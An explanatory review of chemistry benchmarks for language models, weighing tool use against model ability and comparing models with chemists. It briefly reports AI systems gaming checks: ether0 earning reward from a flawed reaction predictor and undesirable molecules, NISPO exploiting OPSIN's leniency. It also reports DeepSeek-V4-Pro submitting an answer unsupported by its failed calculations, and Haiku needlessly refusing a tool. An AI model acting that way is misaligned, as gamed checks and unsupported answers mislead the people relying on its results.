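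Retrosynthesis shows how training can move a tool's knowledge into a model's weights. ether0 had to propose a reaction that used only purchasable materials, and the Molecular Transformer, a network that predicts reaction products, had to predict that the reaction would give the target. ChemCrow needed a tool based on the same design, IBM's reaction predictor, every time it ran, whereas ether0 needed the network only during training. ether0 may also have learned some of the network's mistakes, since a reaction still earned the full reward when the network wrongly predicted that it would give the target. On some open-ended tasks, ether0 similarly passed the checks with molecules that contained undesirable chemical groups. The team filtered these answers out and later added a reward for better molecules.

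ether0 beat human experts and the leading general models of the time on the kinds of molecular design tasks it was trained on, but its skill did not carry over well to other tasks. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure, such as how many rings a molecule has and which atoms belong to them. ether0 scored 6.5%, while the best general model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 47.5%.

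ether0 did best, at 17.5%, when it had to generate a molecule that met a specification, which is close to its training. When it had to list atoms by number, it scored 0.1%. Since it had learned to answer with structures, some of this is probably a failure of format. But most of the other chemistry-trained models also scored lower than the general models their developers had started from, so narrow training seems to have a cost.

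### Where unaided models still fail

According to Bartmann and colleagues, general models can already handle many of ChemIQ's question types. Their own questions are harder for models, although standard software can answer all of them exactly. All 38 models failed on more than 1,000 of the questions. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26.5% at its medium setting to 47.5% at high. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 35.7% at high, beating the larger model at medium.

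Many errors involved three-dimensional structure. The symbols `@` and `@@` in a SMILES string show how groups are arranged around an atom, but their meaning depends on the order in which the string lists those groups. Some models read the atom's handedness directly from the symbols, but determining it requires ranking the groups by a separate set of rules.

Problems with several steps are also difficult. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 203 questions, mostly on organic chemistry, whose answers are hard to find by searching. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.8% and GPT-5 scored 21.5%, while human experts scored 36.3%. Questions that required a SMILES answer accounted for about 82% of the variation in total scores between models. On single-step questions, reasoning models predicted properties correctly about 90% of the time, but the best model wrote the right SMILES string for a common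 name only 56.6% of the time.

Some of these failures probably come from the notation more than the chemistry. When Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5 to design molecules with particular structural features, it succeeded 64.0% of the time when writing them in SMILES and 95.3% of the time when listing their atoms and bonds. A short program can convert such a list into SMILES, so a small change to the software around the model could prevent some of these failures. It would not help when the model has chosen the wrong molecule.

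A correct answer can also come with faulty reasoning. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, had eight models fill in a template with their intermediate steps, which a program then checked against chemical rules and reference solutions. GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time about whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule, but only about 23% of its written solutions passed every check. The checks are strict, because one wrong entry fails the whole solution, and a model may reach the answer by a route that the template doesn't capture. Chemists still have reason to be wary of judging an answer by its written steps.

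In the same study, models succeeded 83.5% of the time when they had to improve one physical or chemical property of a molecule, but 9.8% of the time when they had to improve two at once. That drop is probably exaggerated, because Guo and colleagues also report that the models met each of the two goals about 71% of the time. At those rates, the models must have met both goals together in at least 42% of cases, so the 9.8% figure must come from a stricter test.

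All of these results predate the best current models. The highest-scoring model in ChemInsight, for example, was Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from 2025. Newer models would probably do better on most of these questions.

### When a model learns a tool's job

Whether a model's own skill makes a tool redundant depends on how good the tool is and how easily someone can check the model's answer. Models come closest to fully replacing a tool in predicting NMR spectra, where Claude was about as accurate as the desktop programs and a chemist compares the prediction with a measured spectrum anyway. The programs still have some advantages, such as giving the same answer every time.

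In structure elucidation, software can check an answer more easily than it can produce one. About 44% of Claude Opus 4.5's valid answers in MolQuest had the wrong molecular formula, an error that a simple calculation would have caught. A matching formula doesn't prove that the structure is right, because many molecules share the same formula, as paracetamol and metacetamol do. The model now proposes the structure, but the chemist still needs software, and sometimes further experiments, to confirm it.

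For naming, the check is nearly complete, because OPSIN can convert a proposed name back into a structure. This makes even an unreliable model useful. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5 wrote a correct name 43.5% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one correct name in three attempts and 94% in five. The real gain would be smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on difficult structures such as fused rings. Even so, a chemist could get most names from a language model and a free checker, without the commercial software usually used for this.

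A model can also use such a check to build the tool. In *NISPO*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 write a program that names molecules, and counted a name as correct if OPSIN turned it back into the original molecule. The work took 40 days and about 20 billion tokens, and a researcher set goals and stepped in when the agent got stuck. The program correctly named 98.1% of 103 million molecules, at about 10 milliseconds each. Names from Lexichem, a leading commercial program, passed the same test 99.0% of the time.

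As with ether0, weaknesses in the checker affected the result. The program sometimes uses non-standard abbreviations or drops the last letter of a name because the checker, OPSIN, accepts these. Runcie and colleagues therefore advise against using the program where names must strictly follow the official rules.

A language model wrote all of NISPO's code, so removing NISPO from a chemistry agent would also remove a language model's work, as would removing ChemToolAgent's model-based tools.

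## Can a weaker model with good tools match a stronger one?

A weaker model with tools often beats a stronger model without them, but it rarely matches a stronger model that has the same tools. The known exceptions are narrow tasks, and in most of them a stronger model had already written the tools or supplied examples of how to use them.

These two comparisons are easy to confuse. In the notation of the first section, s(m, t) is the score of model m with tool set t. The weak model with tools beats the strong model without them if

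s(weak, tools) − s(weak, none) > s(strong, none) − s(weak, none)

In words, the weak model's gain from tools has to exceed the gap between the models when neither has any. When both have the tools, the gap becomes

s(strong, tools) − s(weak, tools) = [s(strong, none) − s(weak, none)] + interaction

so the weak model draws level only if the interaction is negative and as large as the original gap. Tools that help both models equally can lift the weak one far above a tool-free rival and still leave it just as far behind once the rival has them too. In the natural-waters test, for example, GPT-5.1 with the simulator (54.0%) beat Claude Opus 4.6 without it (42.0%) but was far below Opus with it (83.5%).

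### Fourteen models with the same tools

Crucible has the most data on both comparisons, because Liu, Li and colleagues ran all 14 models on the same tasks with and without tools. The tasks include designing molecules, planning syntheses, running simulations and interpreting measurements. Programs check the submitted work, for example by testing whether a calculated energy is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the reference. The table shows seven of the models.

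| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 | 2.5 |
| Hy3-295B | 0.211 | 0.458 | 0.247 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 | 2.0 |

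Every model with tools scored higher than the best model without them, which scored 0.242. But when both had tools, Nemotron scored 0.243 lower than GLM-5.3.

Liu, Li and colleagues found that the models that scored highest with tools also gained the most from them, and conclude that stronger models benefit more from tools. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the score with tools includes the gain, and the tool-free scores are so similar that a high score with tools almost has to come from a large gain. Comparing gains with tool-free scores is fairer. Models that do better without tools do tend to gain more from them, but the correlation is only 0.57, and excluding Nemotron and GPT-OSS-20B lowers it to 0.34. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained a third more than Hy3, though their tool-free scores were nearly the same.

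The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a proportion of the original score. Tools roughly doubled the scores of both GPT-OSS models, so the larger one gained more points but a similar proportion. Gemma-4-26B had the lowest score without tools and the largest proportional gain. Skill at using chemistry software therefore seems partly separate from the chemistry a model can do unaided.

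The overall ranking is also a poor guide to some tasks. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find good reaction conditions with a limited number of experiments, whose results came from published measurements. Nemotron, last overall, scored 0.418 on these, and GLM-5.3, first overall, scored 0.333. In most of the Suzuki reactions, the best ligand on average was triphenylphosphine, a simple compound that binds to the palladium catalyst. The three top-ranked models started with more elaborate ligands and rarely tried it. Their knowledge of the literature may have narrowed their search. With only 50 tasks in the set, though, the difference in scores could be partly chance.

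Crucible's 14 models do not include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's flagship GPT models, so its results do not show how much the leading closed models would gain from tools. *MolDesignBench* (2026), a test of molecular design, includes some of them. On one of its measures of molecule generation, tools raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.04 to 0.20 and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.06 to 0.13. The stronger model gained more from tools here too, but a single measure is weak evidence.

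### Tools written by a stronger model

The gap between models can also shrink. In *El Agente Forjador*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a library of chemistry tools, then gave it to five coding agents. The agents worked on 13 undergraduate-level quantum chemistry tasks, such as calculating a compound's acidity in water. Half of each score was for accuracy and half for using a sound method.

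In the baseline condition, the agents had no ready-made tools but could still write and run code with PySCF, a standard quantum-chemistry program. In another condition, each agent wrote its own tools for every task. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | No ready-made tools | Tools it wrote itself | Tools written by Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
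| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 77.1 | 83.2 | 88.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 |

The library cut Opus's lead over Kimi from 18.9 points to 5.7, an interaction of −13.2. Kimi with the library scored slightly higher than Opus without it, but the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

The likely reason is that the library contains correct procedures as well as code. Calculating the strain energy of ring-shaped molecules, one of the hardest tasks, takes many steps. An agent that leaves out the correction for the energy a molecule keeps even at absolute zero gets every later number wrong. The library's functions already include the right steps. Agents using them averaged 76.1% on this task, compared with 66.4% when they wrote their own tools.

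Kimi gained 20.7 points from Opus's tools but only 4.2 from its own. Much of the library's benefit therefore came from the ability of the stronger model that wrote it. The 20.7-point gain may be somewhat inflated, because Opus built the library while working through the same benchmark tasks. The tools would probably suit new problems less well.

### Small models trained to use tools

A developer can also train a small model to use particular tools. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, ChemDiffAgent, which has 8 billion parameters. Most language models write from left to right, but ChemDiffAgent starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in any order. It can therefore fill in the format of a tool call before the SMILES string inside it.

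A stronger "teacher" model produced example runs, and the team kept only those with correct answers, clear reasoning and valid tool calls. ChemDiffAgent first learned to reproduce these runs. It then trained on pairs of runs, one successful and one failed, to make successful runs more likely.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on single-turn tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran in a ReAct loop with the necessary tools.

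| Task | ChemDiffAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, such as molecular formula | 91.8 | 90.9 | 71.4 |
| Name conversion | 97.1 | 88.2 | 56.9 |
| Property prediction | 95.8 | 87.5 | 64.6 |
| Retrosynthesis | 96.9 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| Improving a molecule | 79.2 | 100.0 | 64.2 |
| Forward synthesis prediction | 98.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Reported total | 91.8 | 90.9 | 70.6 |
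| Plain average of the six tasks | 93.2 | 94.4 | 74.3 |

ChemDiffAgent leads Opus by 0.9 points in the reported total, which gives more weight to tasks with more questions. Opus is ahead if each task counts equally, so the two are best regarded as tied on this test.

A tie with Opus is still impressive for such a small model, but the test suited it. Liu, Jia and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and they kept a single-turn question only if a trial agent could answer it correctly with the one intended tool. This filter removed questions on which the tool itself is wrong, which probably explains why Opus scored 100% on retrosynthesis, whereas both ChemToolAgent versions scored only 42%. The remaining questions mostly test whether a model can call the right tool correctly, which a small model can learn from examples.

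The tools helped the model little without that training. The 8-billion-parameter model that the team started from scored 23.3% with the same tools, and training on the teacher's examples alone raised its score to 89.0%. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model trained on the same examples, reached 69.1%, so the unusual design of the team's model seems to have helped too.

On tasks that needed several rounds of tool calls, Opus scored 72.8% overall, compared with 64.6% for ChemDiffAgent and 61.1% for GPT-5.5. Its lead over ChemDiffAgent came from the shorter tasks. With two rounds, Opus scored 98.9% and ChemDiffAgent 78.2%, but with six or seven rounds both scored 44.9%. ChemDiffAgent had been trained on multi-step runs with these tools, which may have helped most on long sequences. GPT-5.5 often stopped early, averaging 5.5 rounds on tasks that needed seven. Its low scores may be partly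 due to a prompt that did not push it to use the tools.

Opus in ChemCrow's scaffold scored 89.6% on single-turn tasks, slightly less than in the plain ReAct loop, so the specialised scaffold gave it no overall gain. The reported total of 72.4% for ChemCrow with DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot be right, because that combination scored 55% or less on five of the six tasks and 72.6% on the other.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions that need two to six tool calls. After a round of learning from worked examples, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on

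F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's calls that appear in a reference solution, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the model made. Both parts are necessary. When the team rewarded recall alone, the model averaged 18 calls per question, where about 3 were enough, and 97% of its runs ended without an answer.

With the same tools, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 54.0% of 200 test questions correctly before training and 68.5% after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, scored 57.0% and 58.0%. This isn't clear evidence that a small model can beat larger ones, because the larger models probably did not run in the same agent loop. The results table labels them as chain-of-thought baselines. The loop makes a big difference, since untrained Qwen scored only 22.5% in an earlier system's setup, so Claude might also have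 improved in the new one.

Most of the gain from training came from the worked examples, which raised Qwen to 65.5% without reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding reinforcement learning after the examples improved the tool calls but lowered the share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%, because the reward covered only the calls and not how well the model reported the results.

*Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a task that simulates improving a drug candidate over several rounds. After further training, a much weaker model became competitive with closed frontier models. These results are fairly good evidence that training can close the gap on a chosen set of tasks, but none of these studies tests whether the trained model stays competitive when the tools or tasks change.

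### Will better models still need tools?

In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), Corin Wagen gives four reasons to expect tools to remain important as models improve. If tools mainly made up for weak models, they should matter less over time. Wagen builds simulation software for chemistry and admits to being "a bit biased".

First, tools store expertise. To simulate a protein with a drug molecule bound to it, someone has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms and decide how long to run the simulation. A good model can often work all this out, but doing so every time uses tokens and attention that a larger project needs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that reusing Opus's library on the quantum-chemistry tasks cost 33–64% less than having each agent write its own tools.

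Tools can also check a model's predictions. For example, a docking program can show that a molecule is too big for a protein's binding site after the model has predicted that it fits. But a check helps only if the model acts on it. In one Crucible run, a tool showed that the formula of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's leading structure did not match the target. The model still ranked that structure first and put a candidate with the right formula second.

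Wagen's third reason is cost. Claude can now predict NMR spectra about as well as common desktop software, but Wagen would rather give it a dedicated predictor, which is faster and leaves the model free for the harder work of interpreting the spectrum. Wagen expects cost to matter more as agents move from demonstrations to routine use.

Finally, tool calls leave a record that scientists can inspect. In an example from Crucible, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations of a molecule's energy, but the software rejected four because they exceeded the time limit. The model used a rough estimate in place of the missing results and submitted an answer twice the reference value. Scientists can easily see from the record that the calculations did not support that answer.

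Wagen opposes the view that advanced models will either write their own scientific software or reason so well that they need none. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) argues that agents should write and test their own functions as they work, because scientific problems are too varied for any fixed library. There is some evidence that this helps. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experiment, the five agents' average score on quantum chemistry rose from 76.7% to 81.5% when they wrote their own tools. Doing so made almost no difference on 11 quantum dynamics tasks, where the agents already scored about 91%.

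New tools can also be wrong in ways that automatic tests miss. In one case study, the agent wrote a tool that simulates a quantum-computing method for calculating the energy needed to excite an ethylene molecule. The tool passed its tests and review. It gave 4.88 electronvolts in a small version of the calculation, fairly close to the 4.29 from a conventional method, but 2.29 in a larger version. The agent attributed this to the simplified description of the electrons and the larger set of excitations, but did not fix it.

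Wagen's position and the prediction that models will write their own tools are more compatible than they first appear. A program that a model writes and keeps is still a tool, with the same advantages of speed, stored expertise and a record. The prediction threatens companies that sell chemical software more than it threatens the use of software. NISPO, the naming program written largely by a coding agent, already comes close to a leading commercial product.

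The idea that models will need no software at all has much less support. Even if a model became as accurate as a simulation, Wagen's arguments about cost and record-keeping would still apply.

### When tools replace ability and when they multiply it

A tool can make up for a weaker model when the necessary expertise is already built into the software. Sometimes one call does the hard part and the model only has to choose the tool and pass on the result, which is why ChemToolAgent's tools nearly erased Claude's lead over GPT-4o on forward synthesis prediction. A tool can also prevent a mistake that only the weaker model makes, as the fixed procedure for elastic tensors apparently did for DeepSeek.

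Tools multiply ability when the model has to choose between methods, judge the results and connect many steps. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent can't recover from errors, then a task with k steps succeeds with probability

p^k

If one model gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 95%, they are only 4 points apart on a one-step task, but on a ten-step task the first succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 60%. Dariani and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their trained Qwen model obtained about 88% of the values it needed, and the questions took 3.15 calls on average. At that rate it would be expected to answer 0.88^3.15, or about 67%, of the questions correctly, which is close to the actual 68.5%.

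*ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) reports the same effect with models from 2024. Its agent had six tools for molecular simulation. Given a molecule's name, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku got more than 87% of answers right on each type of task that took up to four steps. On tasks that needed 9 to 12 tool calls, the small models did much worse, while GPT-4o still did well. Some failures were errors of judgement. For example, Haiku sometimes refused to use the name converter because it wrongly assumed the tool could not handle systematic names.

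A scaffold can make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage. Pham and colleagues had one copy of a model divide a long task into short ones, other copies carry them out, and another combine the results. With this scaffold, small models matched or beat GPT-4o in some cases. It works for calculating the heat of a reaction, because the agent can treat each molecule separately and the steps are known in advance. It would help less with identifying an unknown compound, where each result determines what to do next.

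A small model with reliable software tools is a reasonable choice for routine work such as converting chemical names, predicting reaction products or running a standard calculation, especially if it has been trained to use those tools. In open-ended research, a stronger model will usually do much better than a weaker one with the same tools.

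## What do tests of chemists against models show?

The best language models now match or beat individual chemists on many written chemistry tests, usually without tools. This is good evidence that a model's weights hold a great deal of chemical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about how well models do chemical work, because chemists are still far better at some tasks, such as reading reactions from published figures, and none of these tests required a model to run an experiment.

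### ChemBench

The best-known comparison is ChemBench, which Kevin Jablonka's team at Friedrich Schiller University Jena published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. Its more than 2,700 questions follow typical chemistry courses and range from basic knowledge to difficult problems. The team compared models such as GPT-4 with 19 chemists, and the best models outscored the best chemists on average. When the preprint appeared, Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that models were ahead in every topic area.

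In the university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Körner says the chemists could use Google and chemical software for part of the test, while the models had only what they had learned in training. Tools therefore cannot explain the models' lead.

Jablonka's team also tested two agents that had tools, and both scored lower than the best models. This resembles ChemToolAgent's losses on exam questions, but the reason may be that the two agents had weaker underlying models. The result does show that a system could get a top score on ChemBench without tools.

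The 19 human participants were a less impressive comparison group than Körner's description of them as experienced experts suggests. The team's own account, Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, describes them as colleagues the team could reach because it worked in a chemistry department, and says that many models outperformed the PhD students in the study. The best of the 19 was probably a good chemist, but not necessarily a leading specialist in each topic. The chemists and the models also saw different versions of some questions. The team stored the molecules as SMILES strings, which most chemists find hard to read, so it built a website that drew the structures for the human participants.

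The models' clearest weakness was overconfidence. Chemists sometimes admitted they were unsure, whereas the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. Jablonka found this especially noticeable on questions about chemical structures, such as predicting NMR spectra.

Models have since improved a lot on spectra. In Kamber's test, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted them about as well as desktop software. It is less clear that overconfidence has gone away. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), a test of 40 models on US competition questions, many models, including GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in repeated attempts even when their accuracy was only moderate. Asking a model the same question several times is a common way to detect unreliable answers, but it would have missed many of these mistakes. The best model, GPT-5, scored 93.2%, so it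 made few mistakes.

### Later comparisons with chemists

Later tests had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models beat the experts. In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), models did slightly better than the eight chemists who took the test. In *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), an agent did about as well as graduate students. People did better in ChemInsight, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, and much better in *RxnExBench* (2026).

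| Test | People | Task | People's score (%) | Best AI score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | PhD holders or equivalent professionals | Over 280 open-ended chemistry questions | 48 | Above 48 |
| ChemExplain | 8 chemists | 600 multiple-choice questions | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| NMR spectra | Graduate students | Structures of 15 molecules | 66.7 | 71.1 (with tools) |
| ChemInsight | Chemistry students | 203 free-form questions | 36.3 | 27.8 |
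| RxnExBench | 3 chemists | Extracting reactions from figures | 91.3 | 23.2 |

The AI Security Institute's questions cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of chemical software. Its report omits the number of experts, the aids they could use and the models' exact score in chemistry. The institute's widely quoted figure, that models exceed experts by up to 60%, is for biology, where the experts scored 38%. The 60% is relative, so it corresponds to a model score of about 61%. The institute describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", which probably means the models' lead there is smaller.

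Each question in ChemExplain shows a molecule or reaction and an effect that chemists observed, with four possible explanations. For example, a molecule might resist oxidation because bulky groups shield the part that would otherwise react. All four explanations point to real features of the structure, and the task is to pick the one that matters most. Five of the eight chemists were faculty members, and the others were PhD or postdoctoral researchers. They answered without seeing the papers the questions came from. Their individual scores ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, which was above the chemists' average but below the best chemist's score. It had a small advantage because its answer to each question was a majority vote over three runs.

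Chen and colleagues looked more closely at one of the chemists, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry who marked which questions fell outside that field.

| Questions | Specialist (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the specialist's field (340) | 94.1 | 70.6 |
| Outside it (260) | 42.3 | 84.6 |
| All 600 | 71.7 | 76.7 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher overall because it could answer some questions in every field. If the specialist had answered the questions in their own field and copied GPT-5.4's answers to the rest, the combined score would have been 90%. This comparison rests on only one specialist, who may have been more likely to mark questions as outside their field if they seemed hard. But GPT-5.4 did better on the questions marked as outside the field than on the others, so they were not simply the hardest ones.

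Comparing a model with one chemist at a time also understates what chemists know collectively. The most common answer among the eight was correct on 99.7% of the questions, so a chemist who can ask a few colleagues is much harder to beat than the average score suggests.

The NMR experiment is the most useful of the five for separating the model's contribution from that of the tools. Espejo Morales and colleagues gave an agent the molecular formula and the raw hydrogen and carbon spectra. Its tools cleaned up the spectra and checked whether a proposed structure had the right formula and about the right number of signals. The agent could not browse the web or write code. It found 71.1% of the structures when it ran on Kimi K2.6 and 66.7% on GPT-5.4. The students scored 66.7% in an earlier study of the same molecules.

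The agent's lead is less than one molecule out of 15, so this is a tie. The students were ahead when a correct structure in either of the first two suggestions counted, scoring 82.2% against the Kimi agent's 75.6%.

The team also tested two general coding agents, which had Python and similar instructions but none of the NMR tools. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, found 40.0% of the structures, and Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, found 24.4%. GPT-5.4 with the tools scored 27 percentage points higher than the newer GPT-5.5 without them. Most of that gap probably comes from the specialised tools and scaffold, but some of it may arise because the coding agents had to turn raw instrument files into readable spectra before they could work out structures. The model also mattered, since Qwen3.5-122B found only 35.6% with the same tools.

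Chemists beat models most clearly on RxnExBench. Three chemists and a range of models followed the same instructions for turning figures from papers into structured records of reactions. The table gives F1 scores under the most lenient of three marking schemes. Even on the hardest figures, the chemists scored 87.7%. The answers are in the figures, so memorized knowledge helps little. GPT-5.4 rarely misread the single structures in ChemExplain, which suggests that models struggle to keep track of a whole figure, and perhaps to produce the required format.

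ChemInsight's result needs the most caution. Hu and colleagues define domain experts as chemistry majors at top universities, so the human score of 36.3% is probably well below what experienced professionals would get. They do not report how many people took the test. Newer models may also have passed the human score by now.

Competition results need similar care. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) describes a system that scored 93.6 out of 100 on problems from the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. That is at or above the gold medal threshold estimated from the results of the 2021 contest, which had different problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.6 by itself. The other 23 points came from restructuring the images in the questions and dividing the work among several agents, which no student at the Olympiad could do.

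### How question tests favour models

A language model's training data include textbooks, exam papers and research articles from every branch of chemistry. Chemists forget much of what lies outside their speciality, but can usually look it up. A test without reference material therefore rewards recall, which is what models do best. ChemBench let chemists run searches, but only for part of the test. Hu and colleagues say that people, search engines and professional software can all be nearly perfect on simple questions such as turning a common name into a SMILES string, while even the best model they tested was often wrong.

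Models may also have seen the answers. Chen and colleagues took their questions from open-access papers, which could easily be in a model's training data, while the chemists had to answer without those papers. A remembered answer is still knowledge in the model's weights, so it counts as capability from the model rather than its tools. But it is weak evidence of how the model would do on unpublished problems.

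Multiple choice helps both sides. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the chemists' 73.3% on ChemExplain corresponds to knowing about 64% of the answers, and GPT-5.4's 76.7% to about 69%. Multiple choice also helps models because they do not have to write out a structure, which was their weakest skill in ChemInsight. Chen and colleagues tested whether the wording of the options gave the answers away. When they removed the pictures, three leading models fell to between 20.5% and 24.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording did not help them.

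Such scores also do not show how a system got its answer. *ChemArgus* (2026) argues that marking only the chosen option, or an exact match to a reference answer, ignores the partial credit a human examiner would give and does not show where an error occurred. This kind of marking can also miss bad reasoning behind a correct answer, as Guo and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

The choice of questions can determine whether chemists or models score higher. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% and the strongest GPT-4 system 39%, according to ChemArgus. On ChemBench, which also tested GPT-4, the best models outscored the chemists. The results differ partly because some of ChemBench's models were newer, and partly because its questions follow the courses that students take, whose material is easy to find online. The ChemBench team similarly concludes, in its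 own account on Springer Nature Communities, that if models excel at the exams students take, teachers need to reconsider what those exams are testing.

Most test questions also need an agreed answer that a computer or a grader can check quickly. That leaves out much of a chemist's job, such as choosing which compound to make next. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, from November 2026, introduced MedChemBench to test some of these decisions. Its 99 questions are based on 117 papers and patents, and most describe a drug project up to a certain point, including earlier compounds and some of the results.

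IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points. It earned 95.4% on assembling molecular structures but only about half on choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. One question was about three compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model had to predict how strongly each compound would act inside cells, how easily it would enter them and how fast liver enzymes would break it down. In the experiments, one compound worked at a lower concentration, but another entered cells more easily and lasted longer, which is the kind of trade-off a chemist has to weigh before anyone knows the results.

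Half the points may still be a respectable score, because these properties are hard for anyone to predict. OpenAI cautions that the results do not show whether a model can discover a drug or improve laboratory decisions. It also says it cannot rule out that models had seen the published sources.

### From knowledge to laboratory work

A high score without tools shows that a model can recall chemical facts and apply them to a well-defined question. Finishing an experiment also takes equipment, a long series of correct steps and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. In Crucible, every model did poorly on computer-based research tasks without tools. The UK AI Security Institute calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient".

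The institute has some evidence that models can help people with practical work, though most of it is from biology. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol as those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Laboratory tests confirmed that some protocols written by models were feasible. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because more motivated people asked more questions. People did the physical work in all these cases, so the results don't show what a model can finish by itself.

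Someone who credits the model can reply that the tools were supposed to supply knowledge, which was the idea behind ChemCrow. If a model now recalls more chemistry than most chemists do, it has much less need for tools that look up well-known facts.

This reply is right about widely published knowledge, but it does not apply to simulations, laboratory equipment or information that was never in the training data.

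ChemExplain also gives some idea of how much a lookup tool could still add on such questions. GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 600 questions wrong. A chemist attributed 10 of these errors to misreading the structure, 30 to missing knowledge and 100 to poor judgement, meaning that the model chose the wrong explanation despite having the relevant facts. When Chen and colleagues supplied correct descriptions of the structures and the relevant chemistry, this fixed most of the structure and knowledge errors, but most of the judgement errors remained. Fixing all 40 structure and knowledge errors would raise GPT-5.4's score from 76.7% to 83.3%. The specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry, who had no access to the source papers, correctly answered 60 of the 100 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong through poor judgement.

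## What does the answer imply for forecasting chemical capability?

If chemical capability comes mainly from the model, it should rise across many tasks with each new generation of models, and reach open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) after a delay. If it comes mainly from tools, it should jump on particular tasks when someone releases a tool or connects one to a model, and old models should improve along with new ones. If the gains from models and tools multiply, forecasts based on either trend alone will be too low, and so will forecasts that add the two together.

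In Case B from the first section, adding the separate gains from tools and from the stronger model to the weak model's score of 10 predicts 40 for the strong model with tools, but the actual score is 80. The same method predicts too high a score when tools and model partly substitute for each other, as in Case A, where it predicts 95 and the actual score is 90.

### The predictions against the record

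The view that capability comes from the underlying model fits the evidence well on tasks that need only knowledge and reasoning. Without tools, reasoning models far outscored non-reasoning ones on ChemIQ, and Claude came to match desktop software at predicting NMR spectra.

The view that capability comes from tools holds up well for tasks whose central step a program can do. GPT-4o's score on forward synthesis prediction rose from 12% to 78% when it was given ChemToolAgent's tools. Such a jump comes when a tool is connected to a model, which can be long after the tool is released. OPSIN, the free chemical name converter, dates from 2011, when no language model could have called it. If the tool view is right, older models should gain from tools too, but this is true only above a certain level of capability. GPT-3.5 broke the required format too often to make good use of Coscientist's tools.

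The natural-waters test has the clearest case of multiplication, and its tool-free scores alone would have misled a forecaster. Without the simulator, OpenAI's models fell from 39.0% for GPT-5.1 to 27.0% for GPT-5.4, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the simulator, they rose from 54.0% to 72.5%. The interaction, the difference between these two changes, is +30.5 points. A forecaster who subtracted the 12-point tool-free drop from GPT-5.1's score with the simulator would have predicted 42% for GPT-5.4 with the simulator.

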